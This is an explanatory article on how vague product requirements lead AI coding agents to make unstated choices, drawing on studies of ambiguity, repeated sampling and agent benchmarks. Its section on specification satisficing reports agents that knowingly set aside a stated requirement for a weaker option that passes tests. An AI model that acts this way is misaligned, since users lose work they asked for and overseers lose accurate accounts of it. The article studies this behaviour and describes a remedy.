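# Underspecified requirements in AI code generation, and repair by iterative self-revision

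## What does a product requirements document leave open?

A product requirements document (PRD) describes in ordinary language what a product, usually software, should do. It typically covers the product's purpose, its users, the functions it must have and its constraints, such as security rules or other systems it has to work with. PRD writers customarily leave out how to build the product, so that engineers can choose the best way themselves.

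PRDs vary widely in precision. In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 PRDs for Python projects, averaging about 105 lines of requirements each. One is for a system that picks sites for logistics centres serving McDonald's stores in Anhui Province, China. Its overview specifies K-means clustering, which sorts points into groups around a chosen number of centres, but doesn't specify that number or the starting points for the search. One accompanying check requires a centre, computed by a simpler averaging method, to lie between 115 and 120 degrees of longitude and between 30 and 35 degrees of latitude. Many different programs would produce a centre within that area, which is roughly 500 kilometres on each side.

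A complete specification would fix the right output for every permitted input. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2015), a text for programming students, describes a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs, containing every program that satisfies it. The text calls a specification "underdetermined" when it allows several valid outputs for one input. Its example is a function that finds the position of a value in a list where the value occurs at least once. If one program searches from the front and another from the back, they report different positions for 7 in the list 7, 3, 7, and both are right. Each program gives the same answer every time, but the specification leaves open which position to return.

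### From text to code in one step

In software teams, people used to turn the PRD into a design and then turn the design into code. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) points out that each translation was a chance for ambiguity to surface. A developer who reached the line about K-means could ask a colleague how many centres to use. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code, goes from the PRD to running code without these steps. Wu cites the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw, who says this way of working skips the translation from "the language of the world" into terms a machine can use. The code still has to do something at every point, so the model answers the open questions itself, usually without mentioning it. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) describes the same change, in which the prompt becomes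 the working specification and the points at which people negotiated assumptions disappear.

"One step" is a simplification for the coding agents of 2026, which search a code base, edit files and run commands in long chains. In tests reported in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used tools about 62 times per task. But each agent received a PRD and an existing code base and returned a finished change without anyone answering questions along the way. The PRDs came from real company records, and Liu and colleagues had to add clarifications that users had given later, in conversation, before the texts could stand alone. This suggests that the documents as first written were often not enough to work from.

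### Readings and separating inputs

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give a formal definition. Let *d* be a description of a task. It admits a set of readings

*I*(*d*) = {*P*₁, *P*₂, …},

each of them a program that satisfies *d*, and the intended program *P*\* is one of them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, add the condition that makes a difference between readings count: two readings *P* and *Q* differ only if there is some input *x* with *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*). Such an *x* is a separating input. A description is underspecified when *I*(*d*) contains at least two readings that differ in this sense. Two programs that look nothing alike but always give the same output are one reading.

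Nobody can run a program on every input, so in experiments researchers compare programs on a finite set *T* of test inputs and treat them as equivalent if they agree on all of *T*. This can miss differences. For example, the two search functions above agree on every list without repeats, so they count as equivalent if *T* holds only such lists. A program that draws random numbers can give different outputs for the same input, so a fair comparison of such programs uses either the distributions of their outputs or their outputs on the same stream of random numbers.

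Wu instead identifies open choices by starting from finished code. A choice is open if the prompt doesn't specify it, the code's behaviour reflects one option, and another option would satisfy the prompt equally well but change the behaviour on at least one input. A description that leaves *k* choices open, with two options each, can have up to 2^*k* readings, so ten open choices can produce about a thousand.

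### Missing detail, ambiguous wording, contradiction

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, separate three defects that research on requirements has found to be the most common. A description is incomplete if it does not define the response to every input that can occur in every situation that can occur. (By that standard nearly every PRD is incomplete.) Yang and colleagues have a small example, in which the whole request is to return the product of the digits of a positive integer:

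```python
math.prod(int(c) for c in str(n))                   # 3526 -> 180
math.prod(int(c) for c in str(n) if int(c) % 2)     # 3526 -> 15
```

The second line multiplies only the odd digits. Most readers would never think of that interpretation. Missing detail is a problem because, even if the person asking did want only the odd digits, nothing in the sentence would show that a word was missing.

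A description is ambiguous if its wording has more than one meaning. Yang and colleagues use a request to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list while keeping the order. Given `numbers = [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5]`, a programmer can drop every value that repeats, or keep one copy of each:

```python
[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]       # [1, 3, 5]
list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))                        # [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
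```

A description is contradictory if some of its statements conflict. One of the tasks that Larbi and colleagues altered for their experiments is to get the *n* smallest items from a dataset, "but return one item only". With `n = 3` and `data = [5, 1, 4, 2]`:

```python
heapq.nsmallest(n, data)                            # [1, 2, 4]
min(data)                                           # 1
```

Contradictory requests fit the formal definition awkwardly because no program can satisfy both halves, so *I*(*d*) would strictly be empty. Richter and Papadakis avoid this by counting each way of resolving the conflict as a reading.

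The categories of underspecification can overlap. Yang and colleagues treat missing detail as a type of ambiguity, which they call "vagueness", and further divide ambiguous wording by whether the problem is in a word, the grammar or a whole phrase.

### A PRD with four open choices

The following PRD, invented for illustration, is short enough to examine whole.

> **Goal.** Find out how much a small neural network can learn from randomly compressed data.
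>
> **Requirements.** Train a small network on top of a random projection of the data. Do ten runs and report the average accuracy on the test set.

A random projection multiplies each data point *x*, a list of numbers, by a matrix *R* with random entries, and so produces a shorter list *z* = *Rx*. The network computes its prediction from *z* with the help of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training changes the weights step by step to improve the predictions. If *a*ᵢ is the accuracy in run *i*, the program should print (*a*₁ + … + *a*₁₀)/10. A competent programmer could start typing at once, and would then have to settle at least these points:

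- The initialisation of the weights. Training has to start somewhere, at zero or at small random numbers, for which there are several standard recipes.
- Whether the projection is frozen or trained. *R* can stay as first drawn, or training can adjust it along with the weights. Most people would take "random projection" to mean a frozen one. But a programmer who writes *R* as an ordinary first layer of the network, in the common software libraries, gets a trained one unless they switch that off.
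- Whether each run redraws the projection. One *R* can serve all ten runs, or every run can have its own.
- The random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. The program can leave it unset, set it once at the start, or reset it to the same value before every run.

The document also leaves open the size of the network, the length of training and several other settings. Two options at each of the four points give up to 16 readings. The true number is a little smaller because the choices interact. For example, a program that resets the seed before every run draws the same projection all ten times, even if it is written to redraw it. A program for any of these readings can run without an error message and print a single percentage. How much the percentages differ depends on the arithmetic of initial values and random draws.

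### Oracles, hidden tests and samples

An oracle is any source that can determine whether an output is the intended one, such as the person who wrote the PRD, a reference program or a set of tests. Most experiments rely on hidden tests, which encode the intended behaviour and are not shown to the model that writes the code. MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python exercises, includes a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. Richter and Papadakis found that the tests accept only the largest integer, although returning the largest number of either kind seems sensible.

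Whoever writes the hidden tests also settles choices that the requirements leave open. Onagh and Nayebi wrote 33 tests for each of their two tasks, based on the functions in the task description and on domain rules they considered plausible. One task is to suggest meeting times within "typical working hours", but the description does not give the hours, so any test of the first permitted meeting of the day depends on the researchers' own choice of when work starts. Incorrect code can also pass if there are too few tests. In the newsletter Computer Things, the software writer Hillel Wayne gives the example of a function that returns the largest absolute value in a list and still passes a small set of tests for the maximum.

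The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which one generated program passes all the tests. A related score, pass@*k*, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* programs passes. Both scores treat a program that crashes the same as one that follows a defensible reading of the requirements that differs from the test writer's.

Repeated sampling means giving a model the same request several times and comparing the programs. The programs can differ because models generate text with some randomness. If two bug-free programs behave differently on some input, the request probably left a choice open. Agreement is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model may choose the same reading every time (semantic collapse) even though the text allows others.

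### Three kinds of fault

A program can depart from the intended behaviour in three ways, and the example PRD has room for all of them.

| Fault | In the example PRD | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug: a slip in carrying out the programmer's own plan | The program adds up ten accuracies and divides by nine | Running the code and checking its results |
| Stated requirement missed | The program does five runs, or reports the best run in place of the average | Comparing the code with the PRD |
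| Choice nobody stated | One projection serves all ten runs, where the author wanted a new one each time | An oracle that knows what the author wanted |

Even strong models often miss requirements. Liu and colleagues turned 43 company PRDs into 750 expert-audited conditions and graded the agents' work against them. Their grading procedure agreed with human graders on 95.2% of verdicts. They counted a PRD as fully delivered if the weighted score reached 95 out of 100 and no condition was missing altogether. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model in this October 2026 study, averaged 78.1 and fully delivered 6 of the 43 PRDs (14.0%). Across eight models, 72.0% of the lost credit came from partly implemented functions and from new components that the agent never connected to the rest of the system. These failures seem to reflect unfinished work more than a different interpretation of the PRD.

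The same study also shows that there is no sharp line between the second fault and the third. Some of the 750 conditions are explicit in the PRD, while a reader has to infer others from its purpose. The eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where fewer than a quarter of the conditions were inferred, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. The length of the PRD and the size of the change made little difference. The comparison is rough because it divides only 43 tasks into three groups, but all eight models showed the same trend. The experts had judged that every inferred condition follows from the PRD. An agent that missed one may have overlooked it or may have thought the PRD left the point open.

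Wu calls the pure form of the third fault "working-but-wrong". In one of Wu's examples, the request is for a login system, and the generated code scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that is now easy to break. Users can log in and every login test passes. Wu examined 180 generated programs and found at least two unstated choices behind each, with an average of 3.8.

### Harmless choices, and why some always remain

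Many open choices do no damage. MIT's course text treats a loose specification as a benefit, because programmers can rewrite their code for speed or clarity and, as long as it still meets the specification, nobody who uses it has to change anything. In the essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne calls a specification sufficient when any reasonable program that meets it would satisfy the person asking. Wayne's example is a businessperson who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. The conversion factor could be 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, so 100 miles could come out as 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres. If the businessperson is happy with any of these, the request was sufficient.

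This loosens the formal definition by replacing the single *P*\* with a set of acceptable programs. An open choice is harmless when every way of settling it gives a program in that set. In the example PRD, the number of decimals in the printed average is almost certainly harmless. The initialisation may be harmless if the author wants a rough idea, but not if they mean to compare the figure with somebody else's.

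In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a text precise enough to yield a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. The main example is the specification of Symphony, an OpenAI tool for managing coding agents. It contains lists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial test job. This was a single trial, and bugs are poor evidence that a text left choices open. The argument from length is better, because every gap an author closes adds text, and at some point writing the text takes as much work as writing the program. Wayne objects that a specification remains distinct from code as long as more than one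 program satisfies it. The two positions are compatible, because Wayne asks only that the person be content with the result, and a text can achieve that while stopping well short of code.

Adding more text to a requirements document does not close every gap, because people find out part of what they want by building. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, a 1982 paper by William Swartout and Robert Balzer, opposed the view that specification should be complete before implementation begins. The formal definition assumes that *P*\* exists, but the example PRD's author may never have wondered whether each run should redraw the projection. If so, a program has no intended behaviour to match or miss on that question until somebody asks, or until the author sees the ten results and realises that they wanted something else.

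## How do models settle the choices nobody stated?

When a model settles an open choice in code, Wu calls the result an implicit assumption. AssumptionMiner, Wu's tool, makes a model list such assumptions next to its code. The 180 programs in its benchmark contain 676 of them, at most five each, in six categories:

| Category | A typical open choice | Share of tasks | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
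| Input validation | May the list be empty? | 86% | 203 |
| Error policy | Does bad input raise an error or return `False`? | 81% | 166 |
| Performance | Save time or save memory? | 76% | 151 |
| Data format | Return a position or a value? | 75% | 143 |
| Persistence | Keep data in memory or in a database? | 4% | 8 |
| Security | How to scramble passwords? | 3% | 5 |

The last two categories, persistence and security, are rare because of the tasks Wu used. Of the 180 tasks, 150 came from MBPP and HumanEval, a similar collection of short Python exercises, and contain no assumptions of either kind. All 13 of these assumptions come from the 30 tasks Wu wrote. The six categories were enough for the 180 tasks, but the initial weights and random seed of the example PRD wouldn't fit well into any of them.

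The counts are also approximate. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the reference lists, and two developers (one of them Wu) checked only the lists for the 30 new tasks. They agreed that 110 of 111 entries were valid. But their check covered only assumptions already on the lists, so it can't show how many GPT-4o missed.

### Four choices in seven lines

One of Wu's examples is a common interview question. Given a list of integers and a target, the program should "find two numbers that add up to the target". GPT-4o solved it in seven lines with a hash map, a table that allows fast look-up. The usual form of that solution is:

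```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
    for i, n in enumerate(nums):
        if target - n in seen:
            return [seen[target - n], i]
        seen[n] = i
    return []
```

With `nums = [2, 4, 5, 7]` and a target of 9, this returns `[1, 2]`, the positions of 4 and 5 (Python counts from zero). Wu finds four assumptions in the solution:

- It returns positions. The request asks for "two numbers", so `[4, 5]` would be at least as natural.
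- It assumes there is exactly one pair. Here 2 and 7 also add up to 9, and another program might return both pairs.
- If no pair exists, it returns an empty list. It could also return `None` or raise an error.
- It uses extra memory to save time. The obvious alternative compares every pair in turn.

The last choice, of algorithm, affects the answer as well as the speed, because the request leaves open which pair to return. A program that compares every pair in turn reaches 2 and 7 first and returns `[0, 3]`.

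### Defaults and precedents

Models seem to settle many of these choices by habit. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four coding agents a small web application and asked each to add a function that fetches one task from a to-do list. They looked at six choices with two options each, such as returning the task's ID as a number or as text, or naming a field `completed` or `is_completed`. The hidden tests accepted either option. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol, and each did 15 runs per choice.

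When the application contained no similar functions to copy from, 359 of the 360 runs took the same option as the other runs facing the same choice. All four agents, from two companies, had the same default for each choice. Zhu and colleagues note that each default was the most direct way to write the code in Python and Flask, the web framework they used. Each alternative added something the task gave no reason for, such as a conversion or a wrapper around the result.

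Existing code could reverse these defaults. When all six functions already in the application used the opposite option, 359 of 360 runs did too. The instructions in this part of the experiment told the agents to follow the code's conventions, without naming any. The location of the examples also mattered. When only the three files that dealt with tasks used the non-standard option, 347 of 360 runs adopted it, compared with 13 of 360 when only the three files for projects did. In one setting, Zhu and colleagues kept two examples of text IDs but moved them between files, and gpt-6-sol went from never using text IDs to using them in all 15 runs. Someone who knows only the PRD could hardly predict that. A written rule that took priority over the existing code worked much better, succeeding in 59 of 60 runs even when all of that code went against it.

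Models' default choices of software libraries can be just as uniform. When models were given a free choice in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), every model used the `requests` library to fetch web pages and Pydantic to validate data in every run. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) also found systematic preferences, and warns that non-experts may accept an outdated default without examining it.

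A model's default is often what the user wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, met 44.7% of the requirements that the experimenters had left out of the prompt. But when a new version of a model replaced the old one, performance got worse on unstated requirements almost twice as often as on stated ones.

### Does repeated sampling reveal an open choice?

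If a request allows several readings, one might expect a model to produce several of them when asked repeatedly. Some tools depend on this, and ask the user a question only when the sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis tested the expectation with a simple procedure:

1. Ask the model for a program that fits the description, and run it on a set of test inputs.
2. Ask again, and compare the new program's outputs with the earlier ones.
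3. If any output differs, stop. The model has produced at least two behaviours.
4. Otherwise repeat, up to a limit of *k* programs. If all *k* agree on every input, the task counts as semantically collapsed.

The limit matters because rare behaviours take many samples to find. Suppose that a share ε of the model's programs would behave differently from the rest. The chance that *k* independent samples all miss them is (1 − ε)^*k*. To keep this chance at or below δ, one needs

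*k* = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 1% risk of missing a behaviour on the next sample, at 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Then log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so *k* is 299, or about 300. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 programs for each of 378 MBPP tasks would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against $13 for ten programs each.

They used ten samples as their standard. Solving the same formula for ε shows that after ten identical programs, a different behaviour could still turn up in as many as 26% of further samples, and after 25, in as many as 11%. Even unlimited sampling can't find a reading that the model never produces.

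The experiment, published in July 2026, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Richter and Papadakis used three altered versions of each MBPP task, one ambiguous, one incomplete and one contradictory. They also used altered versions of the 164 HumanEval tasks and of 182 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared programs on the inputs from each benchmark's own tests.

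With ten samples per task, all the samples behaved the same way on 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. With 25 samples, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. The extra samples reduced this share much more for some models than for others. On the ambiguous tasks, it fell from 73.0% to 23.8% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 59.8% to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

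Collapse is harmless when the shared behaviour is the intended one. Richter and Papadakis call it detrimental when all the programs behave alike and none passes the hidden tests. Altering the MBPP descriptions raised the share of tasks with detrimental collapse from 10–11% to 23–55%, though elsewhere they put the top of the starting range at 16%. For example, one unaltered MBPP description asks for the maximum of a mixed list, but the tests accept only the largest integer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind on every trial. Without an oracle, the samples can't show whether a model is consistently wrong or consistently right.

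A model that makes the same mistake ten times in a row also counts as detrimentally collapsed, even if it understood the request perfectly. This probably explains much of the 18–32% rate on the original LiveCodeBench problems, which are hard but detailed. The tests can also mark a reasonable answer wrong, because they still encode the original task, which the altered text may no longer favour.

When requirements leave a choice open, the tests a model writes for itself don't reliably show which option it chose. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built 40 tasks, each with one choice deliberately left open and two reference programs that differ only on that choice. Three models generated 600 sets of tests from the requirements. In 42.7% of the sets, no test separated the two programs, so passing the tests didn't show which option a program had taken.

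Some evidence suggests that a model's repeated outputs differ more visibly when it writes something other than code. Mitsui points to VeriMed, a system in which a model translated each of 64 medical device requirements into formal logic five times. For 12 of the requirements, at least two of the translations were not equivalent. This method also left the other 52 unflagged, though some of those may have had only one sensible reading.

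### Why contest problems hardly changed

On LiveCodeBench, altering the descriptions had almost no effect on the rate of detrimental collapse, which was between 0.92 and 1.00 times the original rate. The altered problems came from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), which suggests this is because a contest problem gives much of its information more than once, in the prose, a list of constraints, the input format and worked examples. Removing one statement therefore often leaves the requirement intact.

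One of their problems asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* different positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. One altered version omits the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, that version has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily low. But the text still includes an example where *n* = 5, *k* = 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). A model can use this example to recover the missing words.

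Akli and colleagues also found that some alterations helped. For every 100 LiveCodeBench programs that went from passing to failing, about 99 went from failing to passing, compared with only 40 on HumanEval. The average therefore leaves out many changes that cancel each other. In one problem, about the shortest route through a network of cities, the model wrote a correct program after a limit on road lengths was removed. The limit seems to have led it to a wrong formula. PRDs vary in how much they repeat themselves, and one without worked examples is probably closer to MBPP.

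### The evidence for divergence

Yang and colleagues emphasise the opposite result, that ambiguous requests make models produce conflicting programs. Their benchmark, Orchid, has 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and BigCodeBench, a collection of more practical Python exercises. A model rewrote each task four times, once for each type of ambiguity they distinguish, producing 5,216 variants. Human experts checked 1,312 of them.

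The experimenters drew five programs per request from each model and compared them in pairs. Their conflict rate is the share of pairs in which one program passes at least one test that the other fails. On the HumanEval tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. The rate between programs from different models rose from 30.60% to 36.45% on those tasks, and from 51.04% to 57.28% on the BigCodeBench tasks that the experts had checked. Different models' programs thus conflicted often even when requests were clear, and ambiguity added only about six percentage points, so ordinary errors cause much of the disagreement between models.

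The two studies are compatible, because the average rate of disagreement can rise while most tasks show none. Five programs form ten pairs. If one program differs from the other four, four of the ten pairs conflict, so a task with any disagreement has a rate of at least 40%. DeepSeek-V3 averages 17.45%, so at most 44% of the ambiguous requests can have produced any conflict, and all five programs must have had the same test results for at least 56%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives at least 29%.

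Richter and Papadakis found both patterns in their data. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, average inconsistency was 2.79 times as high on the altered tasks as on the originals, although more than half of the altered MBPP tasks collapsed. The studies also differ because Yang and colleagues removed the worked examples from the requirements before rewriting them, which may have left more room for variation, and used models dating from 2023 to early 2025.

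Yang and colleagues advise developers to generate several programs and treat large differences as a warning. This is sound advice as long as nobody takes agreement as proof that nothing is wrong. Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they can share a default, as the four agents in the web application did on all six choices.

They also asked models directly whether a request was ambiguous. About half of the requests the models flagged were the ambiguous versions. Half of all the requests were ambiguous, so a model could match that rate by flagging everything. Claude 3.5 came close, flagging 94% to 100% of the ambiguous requests and almost as many of the clear ones. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been justified, because the original exercises also leave choices open.

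Flagging a request as ambiguous is also easier than locating the ambiguity. When a detail was missing from one of the checked BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 reported no ambiguity in 19.6% of cases and reported one without correctly locating it in another 43.9%. It located the ambiguity in 15.2%, and in the remaining 21.3% it also offered plausible interpretations or questions.

### Setting aside a stated requirement

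Richter and Papadakis examined only the finished code, so they couldn't tell whether a model that produced identical programs had missed the other readings or considered and rejected them. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents' plans and reasoning, and describe a failure that looks similar but begins with a requirement the text does state.

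Specification satisficing takes its name from the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. It occurs when an agent raises an option that meets the requirement but commits to another that doesn't, for a reason the task description doesn't support. A careful rereading should be enough to catch the error, because the description rules out the chosen option. In silent resolution, by contrast, both options satisfy the description, and only the user can say which one they wanted.

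Their main example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into structured objects. The task was to write a method that repairs fields that had failed to convert, "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted properly. DeepSeek V4 Flash's first plan was to apply new data only to the failed fields. Its reasoning then identified that this could erase an old error message, which the task did not require it to keep. The model switched to merging all the old and new data, which could overwrite good fields. Its reasoning described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests.

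To find out how common this is, Wang and Zhang asked agents, just before they wrote any code, where they had decided to handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. They used the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The reasons fell into four types:

| The agent's reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
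|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 90 | 227 |

These figures count what agents reported about their plans, and in some reports the agent was only unsure which of two options to choose. Two other AI agents classified the reports, and a human checked only the cases where those two disagreed. The figures therefore don't measure how often the finished code broke a requirement.

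The first row is also close to silent resolution. In the cattrs case, the agent later reported that the text was "ambiguous about whether new data may overwrite an already-structured field". Wang and Zhang reject the reading that allows overwriting, and it failed the hidden tests, but a user who had written "preserving" loosely might accept it. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes another borderline case, in which an agent may recognise a requirement that the author left unstated and still skip it. It suggests two causes: training rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour, and instructions often tell agents to change as little as possible.

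Wang and Zhang's remedy, SatisFix, uses the same question but presents it as a message from the project's maintainers, who may want to revise the task description. This gives the agent a reason to mention choices that it doesn't regard as mistakes. In the next message, the agent learns that the maintainers didn't send the first one and that the task is unchanged. It then has to list alternatives to each reported choice, check them against the description and finish the work.

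SatisFix raised GPT-5.6-Luna's pass@1 on DeepSWE from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, reached 46.24% at more than twice the cost. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SatisFix raised pass@1 from 53.32% to 57.08%. The indirect question seems essential. In a single run with GPT-5.6-Luna, the full method scored 49.6%. Asking directly, without the story about the maintainers, scored 43.4%, the same as no intervention.

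SatisFix helped GPT-5.6-Luna mostly on tasks where the model had reported satisficing. Wang and Zhang measured a pass rate of 55.7% with SatisFix and 47.1% without it on those tasks, compared with 42.3% and 40.9% on the rest. But reopening many choices at once may be counterproductive. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash had reported three or more satisficing choices, its pass rate was 44.4% with SatisFix and 54.2% without it.

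## How much wrong behaviour does missing detail cause?

Onagh and Nayebi tested this directly in a controlled experiment, published in November 2026. Each of their 72 participants, all of whom had taken a course in requirements engineering, wrote one Python function with the free version of ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half worked on the meeting-time task described earlier. The others wrote a function that checks whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. Everyone with the same task got the same short description. The groups differed in what they had to write before they prompted the model:

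- The first group wrote no specification.
- The second filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third filled in a longer template, which also covered functional requirements, invariants (properties that hold on every valid run), negative requirements (things the program must never do), edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

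Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each function. Without a specification, the programs failed an average of 21.54 tests. The short template reduced this by 8.7%, to 19.67, and the long one by 47.2%, to 11.38. All participants had written at least five tests of their own and confirmed that their code passed. So in the group without a specification, code that passed the participants' own tests failed about two-thirds of the hidden ones on average.

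The long template helped most with invariants and unsupported assumptions. The table gives the share of hidden tests of each kind that the programs failed:

| Kind of failure | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant broken | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Constraint left out | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Unsupported assumption | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Edge case mishandled | 48% | 48% | 31% |
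| Tie broken wrongly | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The long template contained no information about the tasks, so participants who used it knew no more about the hidden tests than everyone else and had to work out the missing rules themselves. Their programs improved because their decisions often matched the researchers'. Where they didn't match, a sensible program could still fail, which may partly explain why only one of the 72 submissions passed all 33 tests. Onagh and Nayebi attribute the gain to the whole process of specifying, including the planning, and not just to the wording of the text.

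The size of the gain is uncertain. A plain comparison of the three group averages shows a clear difference (p < 0.001). In an adjusted analysis, the expected number of failures with the long template is 0.48 times the number without a specification (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). The p-value for that estimate rises from 0.029 to 0.205 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the adjusted analysis doesn't establish an effect.

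Onagh and Nayebi also examined which elements of a specification were associated with success. The odds of passing a hidden test were 2.80 times as high if the specification included functional requirements, and 2.62 times as high if it included invariants or negative requirements. Tie-breaking rules (1.99) and exception handling (1.48) had weaker associations. Acceptance criteria were associated with worse results (0.37), which Onagh and Nayebi attribute to their being more common in harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that only the short template has a line for acceptance criteria, while only the long one has lines for functional requirements, invariants and negative requirements. These odds may therefore largely reflect the difference between the two groups, in which case they don't show which element improved the results.

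Participants didn't always include the rules they had written down in their prompts to the model. Those with the long template mentioned 60% of their specified elements, and those with the short one mentioned 45%.

The experiment also measured confidence. Participants without a specification overestimated their hidden-test results by about 23 percentage points. Those with the short template overestimated by about 6 points, and those with the long template underestimated by about 22. The long template led to better code and more cautious estimates, but those estimates were about as inaccurate as the ones made without a specification. Underestimating is the safer error, because someone who expects failures is more likely to look for them.

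### PRDs in mature code bases

PACE-Bench (Liu et al., October 2026), which supplied the 43 company PRDs discussed earlier, is much closer to real product development than two small functions are. The median accepted solution changed 1,465 lines in 15 files.

To produce the 750 conditions, one automated pass listed the behaviour that the PRD requires, without seeing any code, and another listed the changes in the accepted solution. Liu and colleagues reconciled the two lists, and experts in the business then revised or removed 56 of the candidates. Each condition *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, which reflects its business importance and how directly a grader can check it. The score for a PRD is

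*S* = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢφᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where φᵢ is 1 if the agent's code covers the condition, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it misses it. Claude Opus 4.8 graded most conditions by reading the relevant code. Nobody ran the programs, so the score is a better measure of missing functions than of ordinary bugs. Accepted solutions scored 98.35 on average. Code with the expected names but nothing inside the functions scored 4.03.

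GPT-5.6-Sol scored 78.1 points in the main comparison. The other seven models averaged between 52.1 and 68.8, and each fully delivered between one and four PRDs. Missing detail probably doesn't explain most of these shortfalls, because 32 of the 43 PRDs already included users' later clarifications.

The lower scores on PRDs with more inferred conditions, described earlier, could also be due to chance. The correlation across the 43 tasks is −0.41 (p = 0.006), but Liu and colleagues examined twelve task properties, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.076.

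Repeated runs suggest that careless mistakes cause much of the wrong behaviour. Qwen3.7-Max did all 43 tasks three times. It fully met 53.3% of the conditions in the first run, 68.4% in at least one run and 33.2% in all three. About 35% of the conditions were therefore fully met in some runs but not in others, from the same text. The model may have interpreted some of these conditions differently between runs, but many of the failures were probably careless mistakes, because the experts had judged that every condition follows from the PRD.

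Adding background material about the code base didn't help either. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max material such as descriptions of components and engineering conventions on 28 of the tasks. The average score changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points, depending on the material.

### Details that issue texts leave out

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, tried to trace each failure to the stage where it began. Their August 2026 benchmark has 163 tasks from 31 open-source projects in Python and Java. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. AI agents compared the issue with the change the project's developers eventually accepted, and listed details that mattered for the code but the issue didn't fully state. Two authors reviewed every entry. The average issue has about 300 words and leaves 4.53 such details implicit.

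One of the issues concerns OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up data. When a user imports a tab-separated file, the program removes spaces at the start and end of values even if the user has switched trimming off. A programmer could fix this only for tab-separated files, as the developers wanted, or for every format of this type, including comma-separated files. The two fixes could give different results on a comma-separated file with a space before one of its values.

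Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models each, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Terra and Kimi K3. On average the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage where the run went wrong. Its assignments matched human reviewers' in 46 of 50 cases.

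| Where the run first went wrong | Share of all runs, by combination of agent and model |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirement | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

Requirement and planning failures together made up 46.7% of all runs, or about two-thirds of the failed ones. But the method overcounts failures at the early stages. If an agent missed a requirement and also made a coding error, the run counts only as a requirement failure, even though supplying the missing detail wouldn't have made the run succeed.

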